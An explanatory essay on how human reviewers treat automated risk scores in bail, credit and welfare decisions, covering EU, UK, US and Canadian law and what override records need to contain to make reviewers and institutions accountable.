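# Human review of automated risk scores: proposals, verdicts and recorded overrides

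## What does it mean to treat a risk score as a proposal?

A risk score is a number or category that a model assigns to a case to indicate how likely or how serious a harm is. Lenders score the chance that a borrower will default, child-welfare agencies the chance that a child will end up in care, and American courts the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest before trial. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a person still usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings like these. This person, the reviewer, sees the score and either accepts it or overrides it, which means deciding to depart from the score or from the action that goes with it.

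A risk score is a proposal when it takes effect only after a person with the authority and means to reject it has considered the case. It is a verdict when it settles the outcome in practice, regardless of the formal procedure, so a reviewer's signature on a form does not show which it was.

The practice predates computers in courtrooms. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of past parolees to predict which Illinois prisoners would keep to the terms of their parole, and Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Sentencing guidelines, which Albright treats as closely related to today's algorithmic recommendations, added a suggested outcome that a judge could depart from by giving reasons.

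### From intake to decision

Mr Ellis is an invented defendant, scored here on the checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 until mid-2013, which McKay prints in full. Police arrest Ellis for shoplifting. Within a day, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, interviews him, looks up his record and answers twelve yes-or-no questions. Ellis sleeps at a shelter, so he has no verified local address (2 points), and he has no verified means of support (1). The new charge came while an earlier trespass case was still open (7). He once missed a hearing (2), and he has misdemeanour convictions (2). The other seven questions add no points. His total is 14 out of a possible 24.

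The twelve answers are the inputs, and the predicted outcome is pretrial misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again. Kentucky's pretrial service built the checklist by fitting a regression, a standard statistical technique, to the records of earlier defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, found that most instruments in use also rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

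Next comes the threshold, the score at which a case passes from one risk category or recommended action to another. In Kentucky 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, so Ellis is high risk by a single point. The officer telephones a judge and reports the category without the number. The judge has a few minutes, and nothing in the word "high" tells her how close he came to "moderate". Last comes the action. Suppose that in Ellis's court "high" goes with money bail, a sum he must pay to leave jail, and the lower categories go with release without payment. (Kentucky's legislature attached an action only to the low and moderate categories.)

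Only part of this sequence is prediction. The choice of threshold depends on how much jail one is willing to impose to prevent a missed hearing, and that cannot be determined from data about defendants. Albright reports that about 90 per cent of Kentucky's cases scored low or moderate, yet judges had let only 32 per cent of defendants out without money bail before the legislature recommended release for those groups. To match the judges' existing habits, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, but it set the threshold at 14.

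Lowering the threshold for "high" risk produces more false positives, which are cases that the model marks as high risk but in which the harm would not have happened. Raising it produces more false negatives, which are cases that the model marks as low risk but in which the harm does happen. An overall accuracy figure can completely hide this trade-off. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, if fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

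McKay explains that one of the two errors is also easier to see than the other. If the judge releases Ellis and he misses his hearing, everybody can see it, but if she sets bail he can't pay, he sits in jail and nobody learns whether he would have turned up.

Risk scores can also rate things other than people. Insurers score claims, banks score single payments for signs of fraud, and some scores concern AI systems. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes a web tool that practitioners use to classify an AI system under the European Union's AI Act. They answer a fixed series of questions and arrive at one of four categories, from low to unacceptable risk. The format is similar to Kentucky's checklist, but the category reflects legal criteria rather than a forecast.

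### Four roles for the same score

Ellis's 14 can enter the court's procedure in four ways.

| Role of the score | What reaches the judge | If she does nothing | What a different outcome requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "High risk" | There is no decision yet | Nothing special, since no action goes with the score |
| Recommendation | "High risk: set money bail" | There is no decision yet | She decides otherwise, perhaps with a reason |
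| Default | "High risk: money bail applies from six o'clock" | Money bail applies | She steps in |
| Automatic decision | Nothing, or a copy afterwards | Money bail applies | Ellis challenges it |

Albright draws a similar spectrum, from no algorithm, through predictions and then predictions with recommendations, to rules that dictate the outcome. It doesn't separately mark the default, which is the outcome that follows from the score if the reviewer does nothing. SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, reproduces a scale of automation levels for air traffic control that does distinguish between defaults. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation only if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the recommendation before the computer carries it out. The two levels may feel much alike to an attentive reviewer, but if the reviewer is overloaded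 or on leave and never opens the case, the recommendation takes effect only at level 6. A recommendation that takes effect that way was not a proposal, even if somebody could have stopped it.

In June 2011, Kentucky changed the role of its risk score without changing how the score was calculated. Until then, the officer could mention the risk category and the judge could use it however she liked. A new law then recommended release without money bail for low and moderate scores, and a judge who disagreed had to give a reason, which in practice could be as short as "flight risk", spoken over the phone. Even so, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised releases without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent among cases near the threshold. She explains the increase as a shift in blame, because a judge who followed the recommendation could point to the legislature if the defendant absconded.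 The data fit that explanation but do not include direct evidence of the judges' motives.

Another instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, has been used both to advise judges and to help release people without a judge's decision. It adds up points for nine factors, such as earlier missed hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a field experiment in which researchers gave a judge the scores and a separate recommendation in randomly selected cases, and the judge decided. Under a programme that Kentucky phased in between 2013 and 2017, people were released automatically after an ordinary arrest on certain minor charges if they scored below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that judges had previously granted such unconditional release in only 19.8 per cent of eligible cases.

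A court can change a score's role by changing the procedure around it, but the role can also change while the procedure stays the same. Kentucky's 2011 law gave judges a recommendation, which the American Constitution Society (2018) calls a "presumptive default". The median judge set it aside in about two thirds of low- and moderate-risk cases, so in practice it looks closer to information than to a recommendation.

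The more common worry is that people follow the score too readily. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker for whom the recommendation becomes a reference point. Departing from it may bring an audit, or blame if things go wrong, so she follows it more often than its information warrants. A risk category can have this effect even without a recommendation, because few judges would want to explain why they released somebody whose file was marked "high". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. A judge who has only three minutes and a one-word risk category to go on may be in that position, whatever her formal powers.

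It can be hard to tell from a record of human decisions what role automated suggestions played in them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an AI safety study, classifies the tools of AI agents by how reversible their effects are. One reviewer recorded a decision on all 150 tools in a sample, rating 148 and putting two on hold. For 139 of the 148 ratings, he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. Someone who saw only the finished list would find a human decision beside every tool. The study discloses the batch approvals and does not claim that the human and the AI agreed independently.

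### How a reviewer can improve on a score, or worsen it

A score can be statistically sound and still mislead about one person. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its probabilities match outcomes across a group, so that about 10 in 100 people given a 10 per cent chance of reoffending do reoffend. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 defendants with Ellis's answers on the checklist miss a hearing. A model that gives him a 40 per cent risk is then calibrated, and his turning up would not prove it wrong, since 60 of the 100 do. But suppose also that 20 of the 100 have somebody who brings them to court, and that only 2 of those 20 miss a hearing. The other 38 absences fall among the remaining 80 people. The risk is then 10 per cent for defendants with help and nearly 48 per cent for those without it, but the checklist has no question that distinguishes them, so the model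 gives them all 40 per cent.

Some real defendants get similar help. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky's assessment counted the lack of a permanent address against defendants, while the local manager of the Bail Project, a charity, said that her homeless clients came back to court with its help. A judge who knows that Ellis is such a client can estimate his risk better than the model can from its inputs. She may also catch a plain error in those inputs. If the prosecutor dropped the trespass case last month and the database still lists it as open, 7 of Ellis's 14 points should be removed, which makes him a moderate risk.

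Or she may accept the 40 per cent estimate but think jail is too harsh for shoplifting. In that case, she overrides the action and leaves the estimate unchanged. Whether Ellis then appears in court is poor evidence for or against that judgement.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use symbols to compare the model with the judge. The model's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded inputs. The judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for facts about the case that never entered the data and *ε* for noise, meaning cues that seem telling but carry little information, or the effects of her own fatigue. The argument for having a reviewer is that she can use *U*, and the argument against is that *ε* affects her judgment. She cannot always tell the two apart. The review gives remorse as an example of useful unrecorded information and demeanour as an example of noise, but a judge mostly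 learns of remorse from demeanour.

Overrides can also introduce prejudice. The Intercept cites a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) ask whether judges' overrides add valuable private information or bring back the biases and mistakes that the algorithm was supposed to reduce.

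This private knowledge helps only if the reviewer uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, as when Ellis's judge sets bail because the officer said "high", although a letter from the charity is in the file. It also leads to errors of omission, as when she misses a threat in another defendant's police report because the score is low. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reads the experimental research as showing that people discount accurate advice and also rely on inaccurate advice, so the two tendencies do not cancel out. A reviewer may therefore override scores often while checking very little.

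The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer overrides the score, is ambiguous because it counts both corrective overrides, which depart from a wrong score, and mistaken overrides, which depart from a right one. The thing to look for is scrutiny, which means checking a score against the evidence in the case, so that the reviewer overrides wrong scores more often than right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found this pattern at a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even if an override needed a supervisor's approval. An agency can also test for scrutiny by placing seeded cases, whose scores it knows are wrong, in the queue to see whether reviewers notice.

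Suppose the judge sets money bail and Ellis cannot pay. The file holds the word "high", the judge's signature and the time of the call. Did she check the score against anything? If she had overridden it, would the decision have been better, given that judges who depart from scores make their own errors? An override record stores what the model proposed, what the reviewer decided and why. If Ellis spends weeks in jail because of a case the prosecutor had already dropped, does that record show who should be held responsible?

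## When does the law treat the score as the decision?

In the European Union, whether a risk score is a proposal or a verdict has legal consequences. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" gives an institution a reason to put a reviewer between the score and the outcome. If that reviewer counts as the decision-maker, Article 22 doesn't apply, and neither do several related duties to the person.

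### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

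The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court noticed that if SCHUFA was right, she had no way to get a proper explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the score could itself be the automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice answered that it could.

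Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. All sides agreed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that "in almost all cases" banks turn down a consumer whose score is too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

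On this reasoning, the requirement of automation applies to the making of the score. The Court did not ask whether a bank employee had read OQ's application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the score nearly every time. That is a fair inference, but the judgment does not describe the staff or their procedure, so it does not explain what adequate review would involve.

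The Court was also worried about evasion. If only the bank's refusal counted, applicants would lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another issued the refusal. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22.

An agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose bank A refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while bank B reads their payslips and lends to 30 of every 100. The same score is then an automated decision when it goes to bank A, but possibly not when it goes to bank B. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal-news site, questions what the phrase means in practice.

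Where Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision in principle, whether or not the person invokes it. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law firm Michalsons reports that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court for a ruling on whether German law provides an exception. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their production.

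OQ's case involved two firms, so it offers less guidance on a company that runs its own model and has its own employees approve the output. The question there is whether the employees' approval is real. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

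### What a refused customer can find out

The Court considered a secret scoring method again in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Viennese court that heard her case noted that the information she received instead suggested she was creditworthy.

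The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Without one, CK could hardly contest the result. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had wanted the company to hand over its formula, CK's value on every factor and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers. But the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because an ordinary person can't use them. It may be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result (for instance, that she would have passed with one missed payment on file instead of three). A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests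 against the person's.

The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If everyone accepts a reviewer who does nothing as the decision-maker, an applicant could therefore lose her explanation as well as the protection of Article 22.

### Plans to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal no longer framed the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi then welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop that change.

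The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a working draft of 21 May, still contains a smaller change to the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. An explanatory passage clarifies that a firm may automate such a decision even if a human could also have made it, though the firm should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This would help lenders, because an applicant can currently argue that automated refusal isn't "necessary" at a bank that employs loan officers.

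The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks will start only when the European Parliament also has a position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. *Kraj cookie bannera*, in the Croatian business publication Lider, reports that members of the Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments and that their lead negotiators want a committee vote before February 2027. For now, Article 22 remains as it was when the Court decided OQ's case.

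### Reviewers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions in which reviewers work, regardless of who took the decision, for AI systems that Article 6 classifies as high-risk. Most systems that score people's creditworthiness are in this category.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Reviewers can be aware of this bias and still give in to it, and Article 14 sets no standard for how often they must catch a wrong score.

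Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. This excludes a clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score and never gets it. It less clearly excludes a clerk who has full authority but a target of 90 files an hour, although "support" could be read to include time.

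Under Articles 12 and 19, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically while it runs, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. For a credit model, these articles don't require anyone to record whether the reviewer opened the applicant's file or why she agreed with the score. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them.

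Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the right in CK's case, this one applies even when a human makes the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

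Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Council gave final approval to a separate omnibus for the AI Act on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). High-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists Article 26(11) among the provisions with fixed dates. That article requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

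Article 86's start date is harder to determine. The Commission's original proposal postponed parts of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in the chapter on monitoring and enforcement. Under that proposal, Article 86's right to an explanation would have applied from 2 August 2026, before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

### Tests of human involvement outside the EU

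The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the version of the GDPR that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. The new Articles 22A to 22D have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation. An organisation whose decisions are solely automated faces fewer restrictions than it would in the EU, because most such decisions are now lawful if the person learns of them, can object and can get a human to intervene. With some exceptions, the law still prohibits significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

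The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation against the other evidence and to have the authority and competence to go against it. Under its guidance, the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of that assessment, but is not enough on its own to make the decisions solely automated. The ICO wrote the guidance before the 2025 Act and put it under review when the Act passed, so the wording may change.

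California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, must comply from 1 January 2027. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply if a reviewer has full authority but looks only at the score.

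In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. In September 2026, the state adopted a law on firing decisions that AI makes alone. Any rule limited to such decisions raises the same difficulty as Article 22, which is how much a manager must do before the decision no longer counts as the machine's.

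Arizona's HB 2175, which has applied since 1 July 2026, covers health insurers that deny a claim or a prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer's medical director must individually review each such denial, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The rule applies however automated the process was, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is only advisory. But independent judgement happens in the doctor's head, so anyone enforcing the rule would have to infer it from the time spent, the documents opened or the pattern of results.

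Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department first completes an impact assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects on people are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. In the assessment questionnaire, the department also reports whether staff can override the system and whether it logs their overrides. Having these features lowers the system's risk rating, but neither is strictly required to use the system. The directive, last revised in June 2025, remains in force.

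Courts can impose requirements of this kind on themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had rated high risk. Like SCHUFA, the company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn of the score's limitations. Loomis lost, partly because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017, and the ruling still binds trial courts in Wisconsin.

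### One lender under each law

Calder is a fictional lender whose model recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications a month. An employee sees each score and clicks "confirm" or "override". She may override freely, but the screen doesn't show the applicant's payslips, and she spends an average of 40 seconds on each file. In a typical month, Calder's staff confirm 990 of the 1,000 refusals.

If Calder buys its scores from a credit agency in the EU, the SCHUFA judgment applies almost directly. Ninety-nine per cent is clearly "almost all cases", so the agency's score is an automated decision and needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If Calder built the model itself, the answer depends on whether the employee's part is more than a token gesture. It probably isn't, because the employee has only 40 seconds and no payslips.

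Suppose Calder adds the payslips and allows 15 minutes a file, and staff still confirm 990 refusals because the model rejects only hopeless applications. When Calder uses its own model, the law should not treat the score as the decision, since a competent person with authority has considered each case. The law may still treat a score sold by an agency as the decision, because "draws strongly" concerns how closely outcomes follow the score, and that can look the same from outside whether a bank checks every file or none.

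In the UK, the hurried version of Calder would probably fail the ICO's test, but it could carry on if it offered the safeguards. In California, its staff's review would not count as human involvement, because they analyse only the score. But the state's privacy law excludes personal information that federal financial-privacy law already covers, so much consumer lending falls outside the rules. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, an EU version of Calder will need trained staff with authority and support, but a 99 per cent agreement rate will not by itself breach the Act's oversight articles.

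The Canadian directive doesn't bind private lenders. If a federal loan programme at level III worked like Calder, the employee's click would satisfy the bare requirement that a human make the final decision. Arizona's wording would be harder to meet, because a medical director who handled claims this way would be relying on the recommendation alone.

| Law | Power to override | Record of the reviewer's reasons | Proof that review takes place |
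|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Needed for a human to count as the decision-maker | Not required | Indirect, through the general duty to demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Not required, but people can ask for an explanation | Partial: system logs for at least six months |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | Not required | Absent from the Act, but the ICO's guidance expects it |
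| California privacy rules | Needed for human involvement to count | Not required | No log of each review |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Implied by independent judgement | Not required by the review rule | Review of each denial, with no set form of record |
| Canadian directive | Required at levels III and IV | Explanation to the person, not the reviewer's own reasons | The impact assessment asks about a log of overrides |
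| *State v. Loomis* | Required | Required: the factors besides the score | The judge's explanation, which an appeal court can examine |

The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. If Calder claims that its employees decide, it should expect a regulator to ask for evidence, as the Amsterdam court asked Uber. A written policy that lets staff override the score would show only that they have the power to do so.

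Of these rules, only *Loomis* requires the decision-maker to give her own reasons when she agrees with the score. Under Kentucky's 2011 law, judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. At Calder, a rule like Kentucky's would produce ten explanations a month, all for applicants who got their loans.

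## What must an override record contain, and who answers for the decision?

With only ten explanations a month, nobody could later find out whether Calder's staff had checked the 990 refusals they confirmed. Agreements must therefore have an override record too, despite the name.

### The fields and their purposes

The record must include the model version, because the same person can get different predictions from similarly accurate models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 models of similar accuracy from Catalan prison records. For nearly 70 per cent of the prisoners released in 2019, all 78 models agreed on whether the person would return to prison. For the rest, who were mostly close to the threshold, at least one model disagreed. The record should therefore hold the score and the threshold as well as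 the category.

An override record should keep the inputs exactly as the reviewer saw them, with their dates. If the software instead fetches Ellis's trespass case again whenever somebody opens his record, a clerk's later correction to the database will make it look as if the judge had the right information and ignored it.

A reviewer's agreement with a score is easier to interpret if she records her own judgement before seeing it. If a judge writes "release" and then sets bail after seeing a score of "high", the score probably changed her mind. Without the note, the record would not show whether she reached that view independently or copied the score. Such notes take time, and busy reviewers may learn to write something noncommittal, so an institution might ask for them only in a random sample of cases.

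The record must also contain the final decision and the reasons for it. A reason code, chosen from a short list, lets an auditor count reasons across thousands of cases, while free text lets someone check an individual case. The codes should distinguish between a wrong input, a relevant fact that the model lacks, and disagreement with the recommended action. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, a study of a Canadian tool for assessing offenders, gives an example of a missing fact, in which someone scores as high risk but is physically incapacitated. Later outcomes can help test overrides based on missing facts, but not disagreements about the action.

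Some forms already require part of this. Salv's *Enabling Manual risk level override*, a help page for software that rates the risk of bank customers, tells users to enter a new level, a reason and a comment, and the original level stays visible beside the new one. In Ohio SACWIS, the state's child-welfare case system, a worker who raises a calculated risk level to "Intensive" must tick at least one reason and write an explanation of up to 2,000 characters. If the worker selects "No", the system disables those fields and the calculated level stands. The entry on that screen would not show whether the worker had opened the file before agreeing, or how long they had spent on it.

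The evidence field should point to particular documents so that somebody else can open them. The record should also include the time spent, mainly because a very short time, such as eight seconds, shows that the reviewer didn't read the file. A longer time doesn't prove that they did, since twenty minutes may include a break. The software should also mark decisions made in batches. One reviewer approved 139 ratings in batches for the AI safety study *Can You Undo It?*, and readers know about the batches only because the study disclosed them.

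If an override needs a second approver, the record should name that person and include any overrides they refused. Otherwise a reviewer whose manager blocks her override will appear to have agreed with the score. The outcome is added last, perhaps months later. If the defendant stayed in jail, the outcome field should read "not observable", because an analyst may mistake a blank for a success.

### A usable record and a useless one

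Both records describe the same invented decision. The judge hears that Ellis is high risk, finds that the prosecutor has dropped the trespass case, and releases him without money bail.

| Field | Usable record | Useless record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Pretrial checklist, March 2011 version; "high" starts at 14 | (blank) |
| Inputs and score as shown | Twelve answers attached, as of 14 May 2012. Open case: yes (7 points). Total 14, high | High |
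| Judgement before the score | Release. Minor charge, one missed hearing | (blank) |
| Final decision | Release without money bail | Override |
| Reason code | Wrong input | Other |
| Free text | Trespass case dismissed on 20 April but still open in the database. Correct total is 7, moderate | Professional judgement |
| Evidence relied on | Court register entry for the trespass case; charity's letter of 13 May offering to bring him to court | File reviewed |
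| Time spent | 9 minutes, single case | (blank) |
| Second approver | None required | (blank) |
| Later outcome | Attended both hearings; no new arrest before the case closed | (blank) |

Anyone with the first record can look up the register entry and check whether the judge was right. The second record would be the same whether the judge found the error, liked Ellis's manner or pressed the wrong button. The official who maintains the database could also learn from the first record, but not the second, that dismissed cases are staying open.

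Even a full record doesn't prove why the judge acted, because people can decide first and find respectable reasons afterwards. The record should therefore pair the judge's written explanation with documents and times, which are harder to invent. Completing the full record takes less extra work than it appears from the table, since software can fill in the version, inputs, score and time.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

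In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what she did. The forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. For Ellis's judge, the forum might be an appeal court that can reverse her order. For the county that runs the pretrial service, it might be an auditor whose findings could end the service's funding.

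If the county stores every record on a server and deletes it after six months without anyone reading it, the judge never has to explain anything. "Professional judgement" could appear 400 times without anyone asking what it meant. The county might satisfy a statutory duty to keep logs, but it would have evidence without accountability in Bovens's sense. The log still has some value because an appeal or a scandal may give somebody a reason to read it, but a reviewer who has worked there for five years without being questioned will probably not expect to be.

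A forum also has to question the right party. The reviewer can answer for whether she opened the file, followed up an obvious discrepancy and gave honest reasons. The deploying institution answers for its choice of threshold, workload and who may override. The developer answers for how the model works and for warning users about its known errors. An organisation that both develops and deploys the model answers for both roles.

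Catalonia's prisons illustrate the division. Since 2009 they have used a tool named RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Pascual's El País article *RisCanvi* (2021) reports that a research group at the University of Barcelona developed it and that about 800 psychologists, lawyers, social workers and other staff regularly use it. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, found that the full version produced more false positives for prisoners convicted of property offences. The department and the developers can detect such a pattern if they collect the outcomes, but even a careful psychologist can't see it by assessing one prisoner at a time.

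The parties may still disagree about whose failure it was. In March 2024, a prisoner killed a woman who worked at Mas d'Enric prison. The Catalan justice minister told parliament that his last RisCanvi assessment dated from 13 July 2023. According to CCOO's *RisCanvi i responsabilitats* (2024), a statement by a prison staff union, she also said that all his risk indicators were low and that the killing was hard to foresee. The union answered that the assessment had expired after six months, and that it should have expired even sooner because the prison had punished the man in October for attacking another prisoner.

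The union was demanding the minister's resignation, so its account is partisan. But its point about expiry fits the official schedule, under which staff should update each assessment every six months. Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most prisoners' records. If the rating was out of date, somebody should have replaced it before a reviewer had to decide whether to override it. A record with an expiry date and the name of the person responsible for renewal would have shown parliament whether the rating had expired and whom to ask about it.

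### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

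Calder's clerk could take the blame for wrong refusals, because her name is beside every one, though she had only 40 seconds to consider each. If a court finds that Calder turned down hundreds of people wrongly, the company can produce a record of 990 clicks a month and say that a trained employee with full authority approved each decision. A more detailed record could make this worse if every field describes the clerk and none describes the conditions that Calder set.

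One reply is that the record may also protect the reviewer it names. Suppose the clerk writes "no payslips available, cannot assess" and tries to override a refusal, but her manager blocks the override. If the record keeps her note and the manager's name, Calder can't easily present the refusal as her decision. Anonymous or shared sign-offs would not protect her this way, and a reviewer who expects to be blamed either way has little reason to dissent.

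I find no contradiction between the two positions, since each describes a different record.

The named record protects the clerk only if Calder can't edit her note afterwards and the record also includes the time allowed, the documents on the screen and the name of the person who set the threshold.

People can also shift blame onto the algorithm. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an expert on the ethics of algorithms, told Pascual that some people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and reject its suggestions when these clash with their prejudices. The legislature's recommendation may have given Kentucky's judges similar cover. An institution that demands reasons only from people who depart from the score preserves that cover for those who follow it and leaves the others open to blame.

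### Unequal burdens in the Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has built this inequality into a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training materials, which mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. An official who rejects a recommendation has to explain why, while one who accepts it only has to confirm. Some screens in the guides mark the free-text detail "optional", so a rejection may sometimes take little more than choosing a reason from a list.

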